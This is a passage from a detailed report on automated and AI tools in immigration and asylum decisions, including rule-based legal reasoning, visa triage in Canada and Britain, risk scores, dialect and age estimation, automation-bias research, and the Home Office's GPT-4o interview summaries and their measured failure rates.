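The last method, analogy, is for facts that nobody foresaw. If the program listed membership cards and party letters as proof of membership, and Ibrahim had only messages from a group chat, the caseworker would have to choose the closest option. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that relying on users' judgment is "not ideal" but reasonable when the users know the law.

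The best result for such rule-based systems comes from Collenette and colleagues, who used the ANGELIC method to model the right to a fair trial. Their program matched the European Court of Human Rights' actual decisions in 97 per cent of cases on the first attempt. JURI Says, a machine-learning predictor for the same court, had averaged only 59 per cent on new cases by July 2022, with monthly results between 49 and 87 per cent in 2021. The comparison favours the rules too much, because ANGELIC relies on people to turn the facts into answers for the program, while JURI Says had to work from the text. The result still suggests that once people have settled the factors, the remaining legal reasoning is fairly easy to program.

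### Language models that supply the factors

A language model could supply the facts that a rule-based program needs. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes such a design for consumer claims under €10,000. The model reads the documents and proposes facts, and the program applies fixed rules to decide who is liable. The program then lists every rule it applied and the facts each rule used. A person can correct a fact and run the rules again.

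*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) tests a similar division of labour on online posts that may break the German law against incitement to hatred. The language model assesses only the terms whose meaning the law leaves open, and a fixed structure combines its answers. The paper suggests that the approach would suit administrative law. The refugee definition also has a few elements with open terms, but an asylum interview is much longer than a social media post, which a court can read in full.

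A mistake about one factor can decide the case. The table for Ibrahim's claim needs eight answers. If a model got each one right 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right in about 66 per cent of claims. Some errors would not change the outcome, but an error about credibility usually would.

Appeal decisions on American work visas provide some evidence of how reliably models extract such information. Afsharrad had a language model process two versions of the text of the same decisions. The two sets of results agreed on which legal issues a decision addressed in 83 to 85 per cent of cases, and on all five fields compared in 71 to 73 per cent. A stronger model then settled the disagreements, and experts who checked 500 of the final records found no errors. This is encouraging, but interview transcripts are not organised by legal issue as those decisions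 are, and a frightened applicant may mention the decisive fact in passing.

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had people label human rights cases according to an ANGELIC model to provide more training material (*Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*). The disagreement between Xu's two lawyers suggests such labels will be noisy unless the questions are narrow.

Language models can also write the rules. Programmers encoded the British Nationality Act by hand for an early program. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts rules from the Act and tags each one with the clause it relies on, and a separate engine applies them. This saves experts a great deal of time. But if the model gives no valid citation, the system attaches the clause with the most similar wording. A lawyer should check those links first, because similar wording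 does not prove the clause supports the rule.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) also uses a hybrid, but to check whether the explanations public agencies send people meet legal requirements. A tool like this could flag a refusal letter that rejected Ibrahim's account of his arrest without considering whether party members are at risk anyway. It would not detect that the contradiction claimed in the letter was false, because that requires checking the interview.

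### Rudin's case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should stop explaining opaque models and build inherently interpretable ones, which people can follow without a separate explanation. Rudin thinks explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices. The argument is persuasive because an explanation simpler than the model will sometimes be wrong about it, while one that reproduces the model exactly will be just as hard to understand. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model. It criticizes most developers for never trying to build an interpretable one.

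This argument is hard to answer for the visa application by Ibrahim's cousin, because a short points table could use the entries on her form. A government that prefers an opaque score should have to show that it tried the table and got worse results.

For testimony, Kinchin's objection to fixed lists of characteristics still applies, because an entry such as "contains discrepancies" leaves out the calendar. Such a list also cannot include facts its designers did not anticipate. *Context Graphs* cites a similar argument that reasoning by analogy handles new kinds of cases better than rules do. A model built on such a list could be fully readable and still refuse Ibrahim for a false reason.

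A hybrid system only partly meets Rudin's standard, because people can read its rules but not the language model that supplies the factors. The state can reduce this problem by requiring the model to quote the transcript passages that support each factor, so that the applicant can check the factors before the rules are applied.

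## Scores and flags attached to applicants

Many tools that immigration departments already use are cruder than the systems researchers build to imitate legal reasoning. They attach a short label to a person's file, such as a stream, a risk level or an estimated age. Some follow rules that officials wrote, and others learn from data. An official usually makes the final decision, so departments describe the tools as aids.

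### Canada's visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that issues visas, uses what it calls advanced analytics to sort applications to visit Canada. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, counted three such systems in 2020, including separate ones for online applications from China and India. In January 2022, IRCC extended the method to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

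IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes a system that first identifies routine applications, such as those from some people whom Canada has approved to visit within the past ten years. The system approves these applicants' eligibility, meaning that they meet the conditions for the visa. An officer then checks their admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records, and makes the final decision. The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers for a full assessment.

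IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a February briefing for the minister, repeats the department's main defence, which is that trained officers, not its tools, make every refusal. This is a real safeguard, because a mistake in the routine stream is more likely to help an applicant than to harm her. But the cousin has never travelled, so she has no earlier approval to help her. If officers have long refused most first-time applicants from her country, few of her compatriots have one either. Applicants without one get the full assessment, which gives an officer more chances to find a reason to refuse.

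Refused applicants often cannot tell whether automated sorting affected their case, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The article describes a University of Toronto study that compared an impact assessment by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) with thousands of posts on online immigration forums. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists each tool's function and whether it has an impact assessment, but gives no error rates.

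In 2021 the department piloted a tool that used seven rules to sort applications from spouses, putting simple cases in a "green" bin and complex ones in a "standard" bin. The tool also produced reports to help officers assess eligibility, which the department deletes after use, according to Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. If an officer relied on a mistake in a report, a judge would be unable to examine it.

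### Chinook

People often confuse Canada's sorting systems with Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that officers began using in 2018. Chinook displays information from the department's case system in one place, so officers don't have to wait for several screens to load. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) denies that Chinook uses AI. The department's list of tools includes a spreadsheet aid of this kind, which has no decision rules and whose impact assessment is still "in progress".

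The denial is credible, but Chinook may still influence decisions. Officers can use it to process applications in bulk, and a spreadsheet row leaves out much of what an applicant submitted. The department has acknowledged that Chinook can show risk indicators and key words that staff have chosen to flag. If staff had seen many false wedding invitations and flagged the word "wedding", the cousin's genuine invitation would already be marked as suspicious when an officer saw it. She would have the same reason to know about the flag whether a person or a model had chosen it. Canadian judges have considered several refusals in which officers used Chinook.

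### Britain's visa streams and the feedback loop

From 2015 the Home Office sorted visa applications into green, amber and red streams, using nationality as one input. Officers saw the colour and gave red applications more scrutiny, but applicants did not learn their rating. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged the tool with help from the legal campaign group Foxglove. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020 without accepting that it was unlawful, so no court ruled on it.

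One of the campaigners' objections was that the tool could generate its own evidence. Suppose nationalities A and B have 100 applicants each. In both groups, 20 applications have a problem that justifies refusal, but only a full check will find it. The department has enough staff for 100 full checks and approves everyone else. An old rule treats B as riskier, so B gets 60 of the checks.

| | Nationality A | Nationality B |
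|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applications with a real problem | 20 | 20 |
| Full checks | 40 | 60 |
| Refusals | 8 | 12 |

B's refusal rate is now 12 per cent and A's is 8 per cent, although the two groups are identical. If the department divides next year's checks in proportion to these refusals, B will again get 60 checks and the refusal rates will stay the same. If it sends every check to the nationality with more refusals, it will refuse 20 people from B and nobody from A, and all the problems will appear to come from B.

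Counting refusals per full check would reveal the mistake here, because the refusal rate is 20 per cent for both groups. But the rating may also affect how officers read a file. Suppose they become suspicious of group B and refuse six of the 48 sound applications they check. B's refusal rate rises to 18 in 60 checks, or 30 per cent, and the old rule looks correct on this measure too.

To test whether its rule is justified, a department can fully check a random sample of applications from every stream, without showing the rating to the officers who check them. This would take staff time, but any real difference between the groups would also appear in the sample. Canada's systems "do not automatically learn or adjust on their own", according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024). That prevents an automatic feedback loop, but staff can create the same loop by basing new rules on past refusals.

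### Recommendations for enforcement and detention

The Home Office uses another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), for people already in Britain. It searches the department's records and recommends people for enforcement action. Privacy International (2025), a British campaign group, described it in a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The inputs include nationality, criminal record, health markers, barriers to removal and data from electronic tags. The Home Office piloted the tool in 2016, launched a live version in 2018 and has since added rules for tasks such as preparing removals.

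IPIC uses rules written by staff, not machine learning. The rules include or exclude cases, and the tool returns the matches in order of priority, according to the Home Office's account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation, and no action takes effect until someone enters it in the main casework system. Because the tool follows written rules, the Home Office could explain a recommendation exactly by listing the conditions that the person's record met. It withholds the details because it fears that people would use them to avoid enforcement, and the ICO accepted this argument when it ruled on a freedom of information request.

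Privacy International argues that to game a system, people would need to know not only what it recommends but also how it weighs each factor, and be able to change those factors. This argument is persuasive for a date of birth or a criminal record, but weaker for barriers to removal, because someone can make a new claim to create one.

Suppose Ibrahim lost his appeal and sent in new evidence, but nobody recorded it as a barrier to removal. IPIC could follow its rules and still put him near the top of the list. A caseworker would have to open his file to notice the omission. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* points out that staff must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and have longer to change a rejection. The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them.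 It could also remove the imbalance by asking for one sentence of reasons in both cases.

The campaign group also found that the Home Office does not tell migrants about the tool. Solicitors found references to IPIC in files their clients had obtained from the department. The Home Office tests a random sample of data or rules each year, but its answers to the group's requests include no error rate.

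The Home Office has made conflicting statements about a related tool. It told Privacy International that in August 2023 it stopped using software that recommended whether people should keep wearing GPS tags, because there was too little evidence that the software saved effort. A law firm later received a Home Office letter, dated May 2024, that referred to an automated recommendation in one person's case.

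US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used risk scores to help decide whom to detain. Its Risk Classification Assessment, introduced nationally in 2013, combined an interview with records of criminal history, family ties and other factors. The officer saw ratings for danger and flight risk, along with a recommendation that a supervisor could override. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found the tool time-consuming and ineffective at determining whom to release.

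Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had altered the software so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. According to a lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE's New York office released about 47 per cent of people it considered low-risk before the 2017 change and about 3 per cent afterwards. Government policy became stricter at the same time, so the software may not have caused the whole drop in releases. Officials could still override the recommendation, but very few people were released. Explaining a detainee's risk ratings would not have shown why the software did not recommend release, because the recommendation no longer depended on those ratings.

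ICE also scores people it monitors outside detention. The department's 2024 inventory of AI uses includes the "Hurricane Score", a machine-learning estimate of how likely someone is to abscond, which officers consider when deciding how closely to supervise that person. The inventory discloses that the score exists, but people cannot look up their own score in it. It also predates the current administration's changes to enforcement, so it is weak evidence of how ICE uses the score in 2026.

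### German dialect recognition

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees introduced dialect recognition in 2017 for applicants without identity papers. The applicant describes a picture aloud for about two minutes. The software compares the recording with samples of known dialects and gives a percentage for each, such as 70 per cent Levantine Arabic. The caseworker sees these percentages in the file and can question the applicant about them. Derya Ozkul's survey *Automating Immigration and Asylum* (2023) lists the tool among those in use in Europe, so the evidence of routine use is three years old.

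The agency has put the error rate for Arabic dialects at about 15 per cent, down from an initial 20 per cent. Suppose 100 people say they are Syrian and 95 of them are telling the truth. If the software is wrong 15 per cent of the time for both honest and dishonest applicants, it will flag a mismatch for about 14 honest applicants and four dishonest ones. A caseworker who treated a mismatch as proof of lying would be wrong in more than three-quarters of those cases.

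Even a correct result from a dialect recognition tool does not establish an applicant's nationality. Dialects cross borders, and a child of Syrian parents may have grown up in Egypt. The tool's best use is to prompt a question at interview. To answer that question properly, the applicant needs the recording, the full list of percentages and the error rate for the dialect, and may need an independent linguist to listen to the recording.

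### Estimating age from a face

Suppose Ibrahim's 16-year-old brother reaches Britain without documents and an officer doubts his age. Current policy treats him as a child unless two officers independently conclude that his appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that he is "significantly over 18". If they do, he may go to adult accommodation and face detention. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, stresses that this usually happens before he has seen a lawyer. He cannot appeal against the decision and can challenge it only through judicial review.

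The government plans to give officers age estimates from facial age estimation software. A supplier trains the software on photographs of people whose ages are known, and it then estimates a person's age from a new photograph. Officers do not yet use the software, according to the Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (May 2026). The department is testing it throughout 2026 and intends to introduce it at the border in 2027.

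Officers already make many mistakes, so the case for trying something new is strong. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 17 per cent of the people whom officers initially treated as adults between July and December 2025 turned out to be children. In an inspector's earlier sample, local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people who had been treated as adults, and 22 of them were children. The rate in that sample is probably higher because doubtful cases are more likely to reach a local authority. A good age estimate could prevent officers from treating some children as adults, and it could also stop adults from being placed with children.

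Even the best systems misjudge age by about 2.5 years on average around the ages of 16 to 18, according to the guide. To allow for this, a department can set a "challenge age" above 18 and treat only people with estimates at or above it as possible adults. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a threshold of 18 would classify about 37 per cent of 17-year-olds as adults and 26 per cent of 20-year-olds as children. Raising the threshold to 21 would reduce the share of 17-year-olds classified as adults to about 10 per cent, but increase the share of 20-year-olds classified as children to about 63 per cent. As with an outcome predictor's cut-off, the choice depends on which error ministers consider worse.

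Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025 that tested seven age-estimation algorithms on 2.5 million images. The best supplier's algorithm estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. People from Sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group to have their age questioned in 2025.

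Lighthouse Reports then analysed public tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of software from Cognitec, the company the Home Office chose. With a threshold of 18, the software classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in webcam photographs from the US border, and more than a third in better photographs from an immigration office. It classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, but fewer than a quarter of Eastern European 16-year-olds.

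These figures are not a forecast of how many children Britain would misclassify, because officers will make the decision and the Home Office may use a higher threshold. But they suggest that photograph quality matters a great deal. The Home Office found that pictures from first encounters, when officers usually question someone's age, were routinely worse than later pictures of the same people. A supplier's score on good photographs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at first encounters. Singal (2026) similarly finds in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking of algorithms changes with image resolution, threshold and demographics.

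A West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classified as an adult when the threshold is 18, and more than ten times as likely when it is 24. The ratio rises, which Lighthouse Reports treats as a growing disparity, but fewer children from either group are misclassified at 24. For instance, if the rates fell from 50 and 22 per cent to 5 and 0.5 per cent, the ratio would rise while the gap shrank from 28 percentage points to 4.5. An auditor should report both the ratio and the gap.

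The Human Rights Watch article *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. EIN, a British immigration law service, reports that the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium wants any use to remain advisory and to begin only after independent validation. The Home Office says it has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its tests. Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood* (October 2026) accuses the Home Secretary of refusing to publish the impact assessments.

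Feature attribution would not help the brother much. It could highlight the parts of the photograph that raised the age estimate, but he cannot dispute a feature such as his jawline. He could make better use of the photograph itself, the estimate, the threshold and the error rate for boys of his age and region.

The age-estimation software could also weaken the rule that two officers must judge independently. If both first see an age estimate of 22, they may agree only because they relied on the same error. The Home Office says that officers will use the software to test their own judgment, which implies that they should form one beforehand. It could enforce this order by hiding the estimate until each officer has recorded a view. It could also let the estimate count only in favour of treating someone as a child. That would protect a child wrongly estimated to be 22, but it would give up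 the government's aim of identifying more adults.

### How well people check a machine

Departments rely on human reviewers to catch errors like these. Critics reply that automation bias will lead officials to accept the tool's output. Experiments don't fully support either side.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about school teachers after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In samples of 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. Citizens in the second sample were more likely to follow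 advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent Dutch scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks had made them wary.

This is good evidence against the idea that officials defer to anything a computer produces. But the study compared computer advice with human advice, so it does not show that people resist bad advice in general. Participants could also see the conflicting evidence, unlike a caseworker who sees only a score.

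In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock policing system. Half the recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed those that matched their intuition, and the explanations had no measurable effect on trust. This suggests that an asylum official who already doubts Ibrahim will accept a score that supports the doubt and dismiss one that challenges it.

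In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had more than a thousand online workers judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made the workers more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. A fluent explanation of why an applicant is high-risk may likewise make an official more likely to accept that rating, even when it is wrong.

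In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations do help under some conditions. Across five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for correct ones. They seem to check the AI's answer when checking is worth the effort, and a department can influence whether it is.

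When a tool flags a possible contradiction in an applicant's transcript, a link to the two lines involved makes it easier to check. A list of feature weights doesn't, because the official still has to find the evidence. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos used 199 participants to test designs that make people take an extra step, such as deciding before they see the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. Officials with a backlog may dislike them too.

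Maze tasks done by online workers differ greatly from asylum decisions, so evidence from real officials matters more. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied American child welfare hotline staff who had been shown some incorrect risk scores because of a system fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They could hear the caller's account and look up other records, which gave them a way to notice the mistake.

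### Conditions for a meaningful review

The hotline result suggests that reviewers can be a useful safeguard when they have independent information and some freedom to act on it. ICE's detention software shows that a formal power to override may achieve little without those conditions. Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing that human oversight policies can legitimise faulty tools because people often cannot do the checking the policies assume. He proposes that before adopting a tool, governments should have to show that it is suitable and that people can oversee it.

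A reviewer needs enough time. A caseworker with 40 recommendations to review in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which may be enough to confirm a missed appointment but not to read an asylum file. The reviewer also needs the source material, such as the voice recording behind a dialect result or the full application behind a Chinook row.

For reviewers to have the authority to disagree with a recommendation, rejecting it should take no more work than accepting it, and managers should not treat a high rejection rate as poor performance. When a decision is as serious as treating someone as an adult, the reviewer also has to be able to postpone it and ask for more evidence.

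Finally, the department has to record when caseworkers disagree with the tool and interpret those records carefully. Suppose a caseworker accepts 98 of 100 recommendations. If 98 of the recommendations were correct, the caseworker may have done an excellent job. If only 80 were correct, the caseworker accepted at least 18 wrong ones, but the log would look the same. To tell the difference, the department could have other officials decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the tool's output.

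## AI summaries of interviews and country information

An AI summary is harder to check than a risk score because an official may read it instead of the applicant's file. An official who doubts a risk score can go back to the file, but one who has read only the summary may see no reason to doubt it.

The Home Office has two tools that write such summaries. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of an asylum interview. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers typed questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Open Rights Group reports that both use a Microsoft cloud service to access GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Illingworth points out that no published government document names the model.

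### From transcript to decision

Ibrahim's transcript might run to 50 pages. ACS combines it with the Home Office's prompt into one text. The model calculates how likely each possible next word (or part of a word) is, picks one, and repeats this until the summary is complete. It writes new sentences instead of copying them from the transcript, so the summary doesn't show what has been left out. The caseworker reads the summary, and is expected to read the transcript as well, before writing the decision.

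A caseworker asks APS a question, such as "Do the police detain students for handing out leaflets?" APS searches the Home Office's country policy notes and its researchers' replies to earlier requests, then writes an answer with references. Caseworkers must open the full source document before relying on the answer, which can be wrong because the search missed the right passage or because the model misreported it.

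Errors in the generated text may be omissions, distortions or inventions:

| Error | In Ibrahim's summary | In an answer about his country | How a caseworker could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out his explanation about the calendar | Leaves out a report of detained students | Read the whole transcript or country note |
| Distortion | Turns "my aunt said the police came back" into "the police came back" | Turns "we found no reports of detention" into "detention does not occur" | Compare the sentence with its source |
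| Invention | Adds a criminal charge he never mentioned | Cites a country note that does not exist | Look for the source and fail to find it |

Inventions get the most publicity, but a caseworker who looks for the source has a good chance of catching one. Distortions are harder to catch because the source exists and roughly matches. The sentence about the aunt could hurt Ibrahim later, because he would seem to be changing his story if he told a judge that he had only heard about the police visit. Omissions are the hardest to notice because there is no sentence to check. Only someone who knows the whole interview can see that the calendar is missing.

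A false reference can get past a department's own checks and into a refusal letter. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026), an article on the news site Bladi.net, describes a Moroccan woman who said she had fled a forced marriage. The Home Office refused her and her child asylum, citing a supposed official note that they could safely return. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. The error alone does not prove that an official used AI, because people can also cite documents that don't exist.

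### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers with and without each tool.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
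| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

ACS users spent 32 per cent less time reviewing transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. APS saved caseworkers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while they wrote the decision. The two groups in the APS pilot had similar mixes of nationalities and types of claim, so an easier caseload probably does not explain the saving.

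Technical specialists checked all the ACS summaries before caseworkers saw any, and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office does not say how many were inaccurate and how many were incomplete, although the difference matters because caseworkers are much less likely to notice a missing fact than a false one. When someone later requested material about the evaluation under freedom of information law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold it under exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence.

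Of the 26 users who replied to the survey, six (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries. About 20 (77 per cent) found that a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. The second ACS survey received six replies, which the Home Office left out.

The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time, presumably because they had to find the passages themselves. APS did give references, and users found its information and references sufficient for 82 per cent of their queries. Of the APS survey respondents, 79 per cent were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and 5 per cent were not.

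Neither tool measurably changed the quality of decisions. Home Office reviewers checked a sample from each group and found that similar shares met the standard. They did not attribute any of the failures in the ACS group to the tool. This is mildly reassuring but weak evidence about ACS as caseworkers use it today, because the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, and nobody checks every summary now.

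The sample was also too small to rule out serious harm. Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration, Tuckett (2026), calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 51 per cent of decisions met the standard in the year to March 2025. If about half of decisions normally do, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups, even with all 429 cases in the ACS pilot checked. Reviewers checked fewer, so a tool that spoiled one decision in ten could easily have gone undetected.

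The Home Office also acknowledges that it chose the offices because they were available and that caseworkers reported their own times. Claimants of the most common nationality had similar outcomes with and without ACS, but the numbers were too small to test every group. The department could not yet say whether either tool was worth its cost. It recommended fixing known faults and continuing to monitor both tools if it extended their use. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods.

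Most of the caseworkers surveyed for the evaluation said that ACS helped them understand the case. If a summary shapes how a caseworker understands an applicant's claim, it can influence the decision even though the caseworker makes it. One of the evaluation's conclusions is therefore hard to accept. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced or could influence their decisions, because ACS does not replace any stage of the process.

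### What the checks on live summaries found

Every caseworker deciding claims had access to Asylum Policy Search (APS) by July 2025 and to Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) from April 2026. Home Office specialists then checked 203 ACS summaries over about four months. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22 per cent of the total.

In September the department explained its test in a freedom of information response, which Illingworth quotes. Specialists score each summary on five criteria, but a summary fails only if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, does not by itself fail a summary.

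This is the test's most serious flaw, because it gives the least weight to the error caseworkers are least able to notice. A specialist who saw that a vital fact was missing might still fail the summary as not useful. But a clear, accurate account of Ibrahim's arrest could pass without mentioning the calendar, because it could still help a caseworker get to know the case.

The published totals leave 19 summaries that neither passed nor failed. Specialists send failed or flagged summaries to a second review, which covered 56. If those 56 included all 45 failures, the other 11 probably came from the 19, leaving eight of the 19 unexplained.

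The second review failed 30 of the 56. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) explains that the campaigners divide these 30 by the original 203 to get a second failure rate of 15 per cent. That would be the better estimate if the second review corrected mistakes in the first. If all 19 unexplained summaries were bad, the first-stage rate would rise from 22 to 32 per cent. Even the lowest rate means that about one summary in seven was unfit to use.

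The failure rates for ACS summaries in live use, which Open Rights Group calls significantly higher than the 9 per cent in the pilot, do not show that the tool has got worse, because the two tests differed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for inaccuracy or missing information. The live test can also fail a summary for being unhelpful, and does not automatically fail one for leaving things out. The pilot figure covers every summary produced in two offices, while the live figure comes from a small sample, and it is unclear how the specialists chose that sample. The prompt or the mix of cases may also have changed. To find out whether the tool has improved, the Home Office could ask the same specialists to mark old and new summaries together, without telling them which are which.

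Critics worry that the sample of 203 summaries is too small, and put it at 0.3 per cent of the total. The number of summaries is not public, so that percentage relies on an estimate that the department handled about 70,000 cases in the period. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true first-stage failure rate is probably between 16 and 28 per cent, whether ACS wrote 10,000 summaries or 70,000. Checking so few is still a problem because the rest reach caseworkers unchecked, including roughly the same share of bad summaries.

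Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If ACS wrote only 1,000 summaries a month and 22 per cent were bad, caseworkers would have received about 880 bad summaries over that period and reported fewer than one in a hundred. Many caseworkers may have spotted a mistake but been too busy to report it, so the number of reports is weak evidence of how often they notice mistakes.

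Even less is known about the accuracy of APS in live use. In April 2026 ministers said experts were still testing it with the department's country information team. By August that testing had stopped, according to Anna Turley, who had replaced Norris as minister. Country information changes after events such as coups and ceasefires, so a test from the spring may not reveal that the tool is giving out-of-date answers in the autumn.

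### What the borders inspector found

Inspectors gathered the evidence for Tuckett's June 2026 report between June and December 2025, so the report is useful on APS but too early to cover the general release of ACS. Tuckett described AI in asylum casework as in its infancy and found that the effectiveness and reliability of APS varied. Some staff didn't know about the tool, which managers blamed on the simultaneous launch of Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant.

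Caseworkers are not allowed to use Copilot for asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents. A reasonable argument for having APS is that it is an approved tool that searches only official country notes, which makes it safer than a chatbot that can draw on any source. Withdrawing it could push some caseworkers towards worse substitutes.

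Of the 252 decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey questions about AI, 142 had not used any AI tool in interviews or decisions, 95 had used APS, six had used ACS, and 38 had used something else. When asked whether the tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 72 agreed, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. That is 138 answers, but only 110 respondents had used a tool, so some must have rated tools they had never tried. The survey closed in early August 2025, only weeks after APS had reached every office.

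Inspectors also read files in which interviewers had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not properly explored important facts. A summarising tool cannot recover information that the interview never recorded. If Ibrahim's interviewer cut him off before he could mention the calendar, even a perfect summary of the transcript would leave it out.

### Reading everything in less time

The government responds to most criticism of ACS by saying that nobody should rely on the summary alone. In another answer titled *Asylum* (2026), Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that they cannot use the tool to decide it. Routine quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted in support of a claim. A caseworker who reads all the evidence, as required, will see Ibrahim's explanation in the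 transcript even though the summary leaves it out.

Ministers also point to the time the tool saves. When an MP asked about the merits of AI in asylum work, Norris's March 2026 reply, also titled *Asylum*, cited the 23 minutes saved. Illingworth objects that those minutes were spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

A caseworker may read a transcript once after the interview and again weeks later, before writing the decision. A summary could shorten the second reading without affecting the first. The Home Office describes the tool's purpose partly as helping staff get to know a case again, and pilot users called the summaries a refresher.

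The times still give some cause for concern. A 50-page transcript with 300 words a page takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Caseworkers took an average of 72 minutes without ACS and 49 with it. Many transcripts are shorter, so the averages do not prove that anyone skipped pages, but a caseworker could hardly read a long transcript carefully and still save the advertised time.

Whether a decision-maker notices an omission from a summary may depend on who conducted the interview. In the inspectors' survey, 73 per cent of decision-makers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same person interviews the claimant and decides the claim. Someone who heard Ibrahim explain the calendar might remember it when the summary leaves it out. But in the year or so to May 2025, caseworkers were leaving at an annual rate of 42 per cent, typically after about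 11 months. If Ibrahim's interviewer has left, the next caseworker may first learn of his account from the summary.

Eighty-four per cent of the caseworkers surveyed thought that senior managers put quantity before quality, and managers raised productivity targets in July 2025. Telling caseworkers to read everything is a less convincing safeguard if their targets leave too little time to do so.

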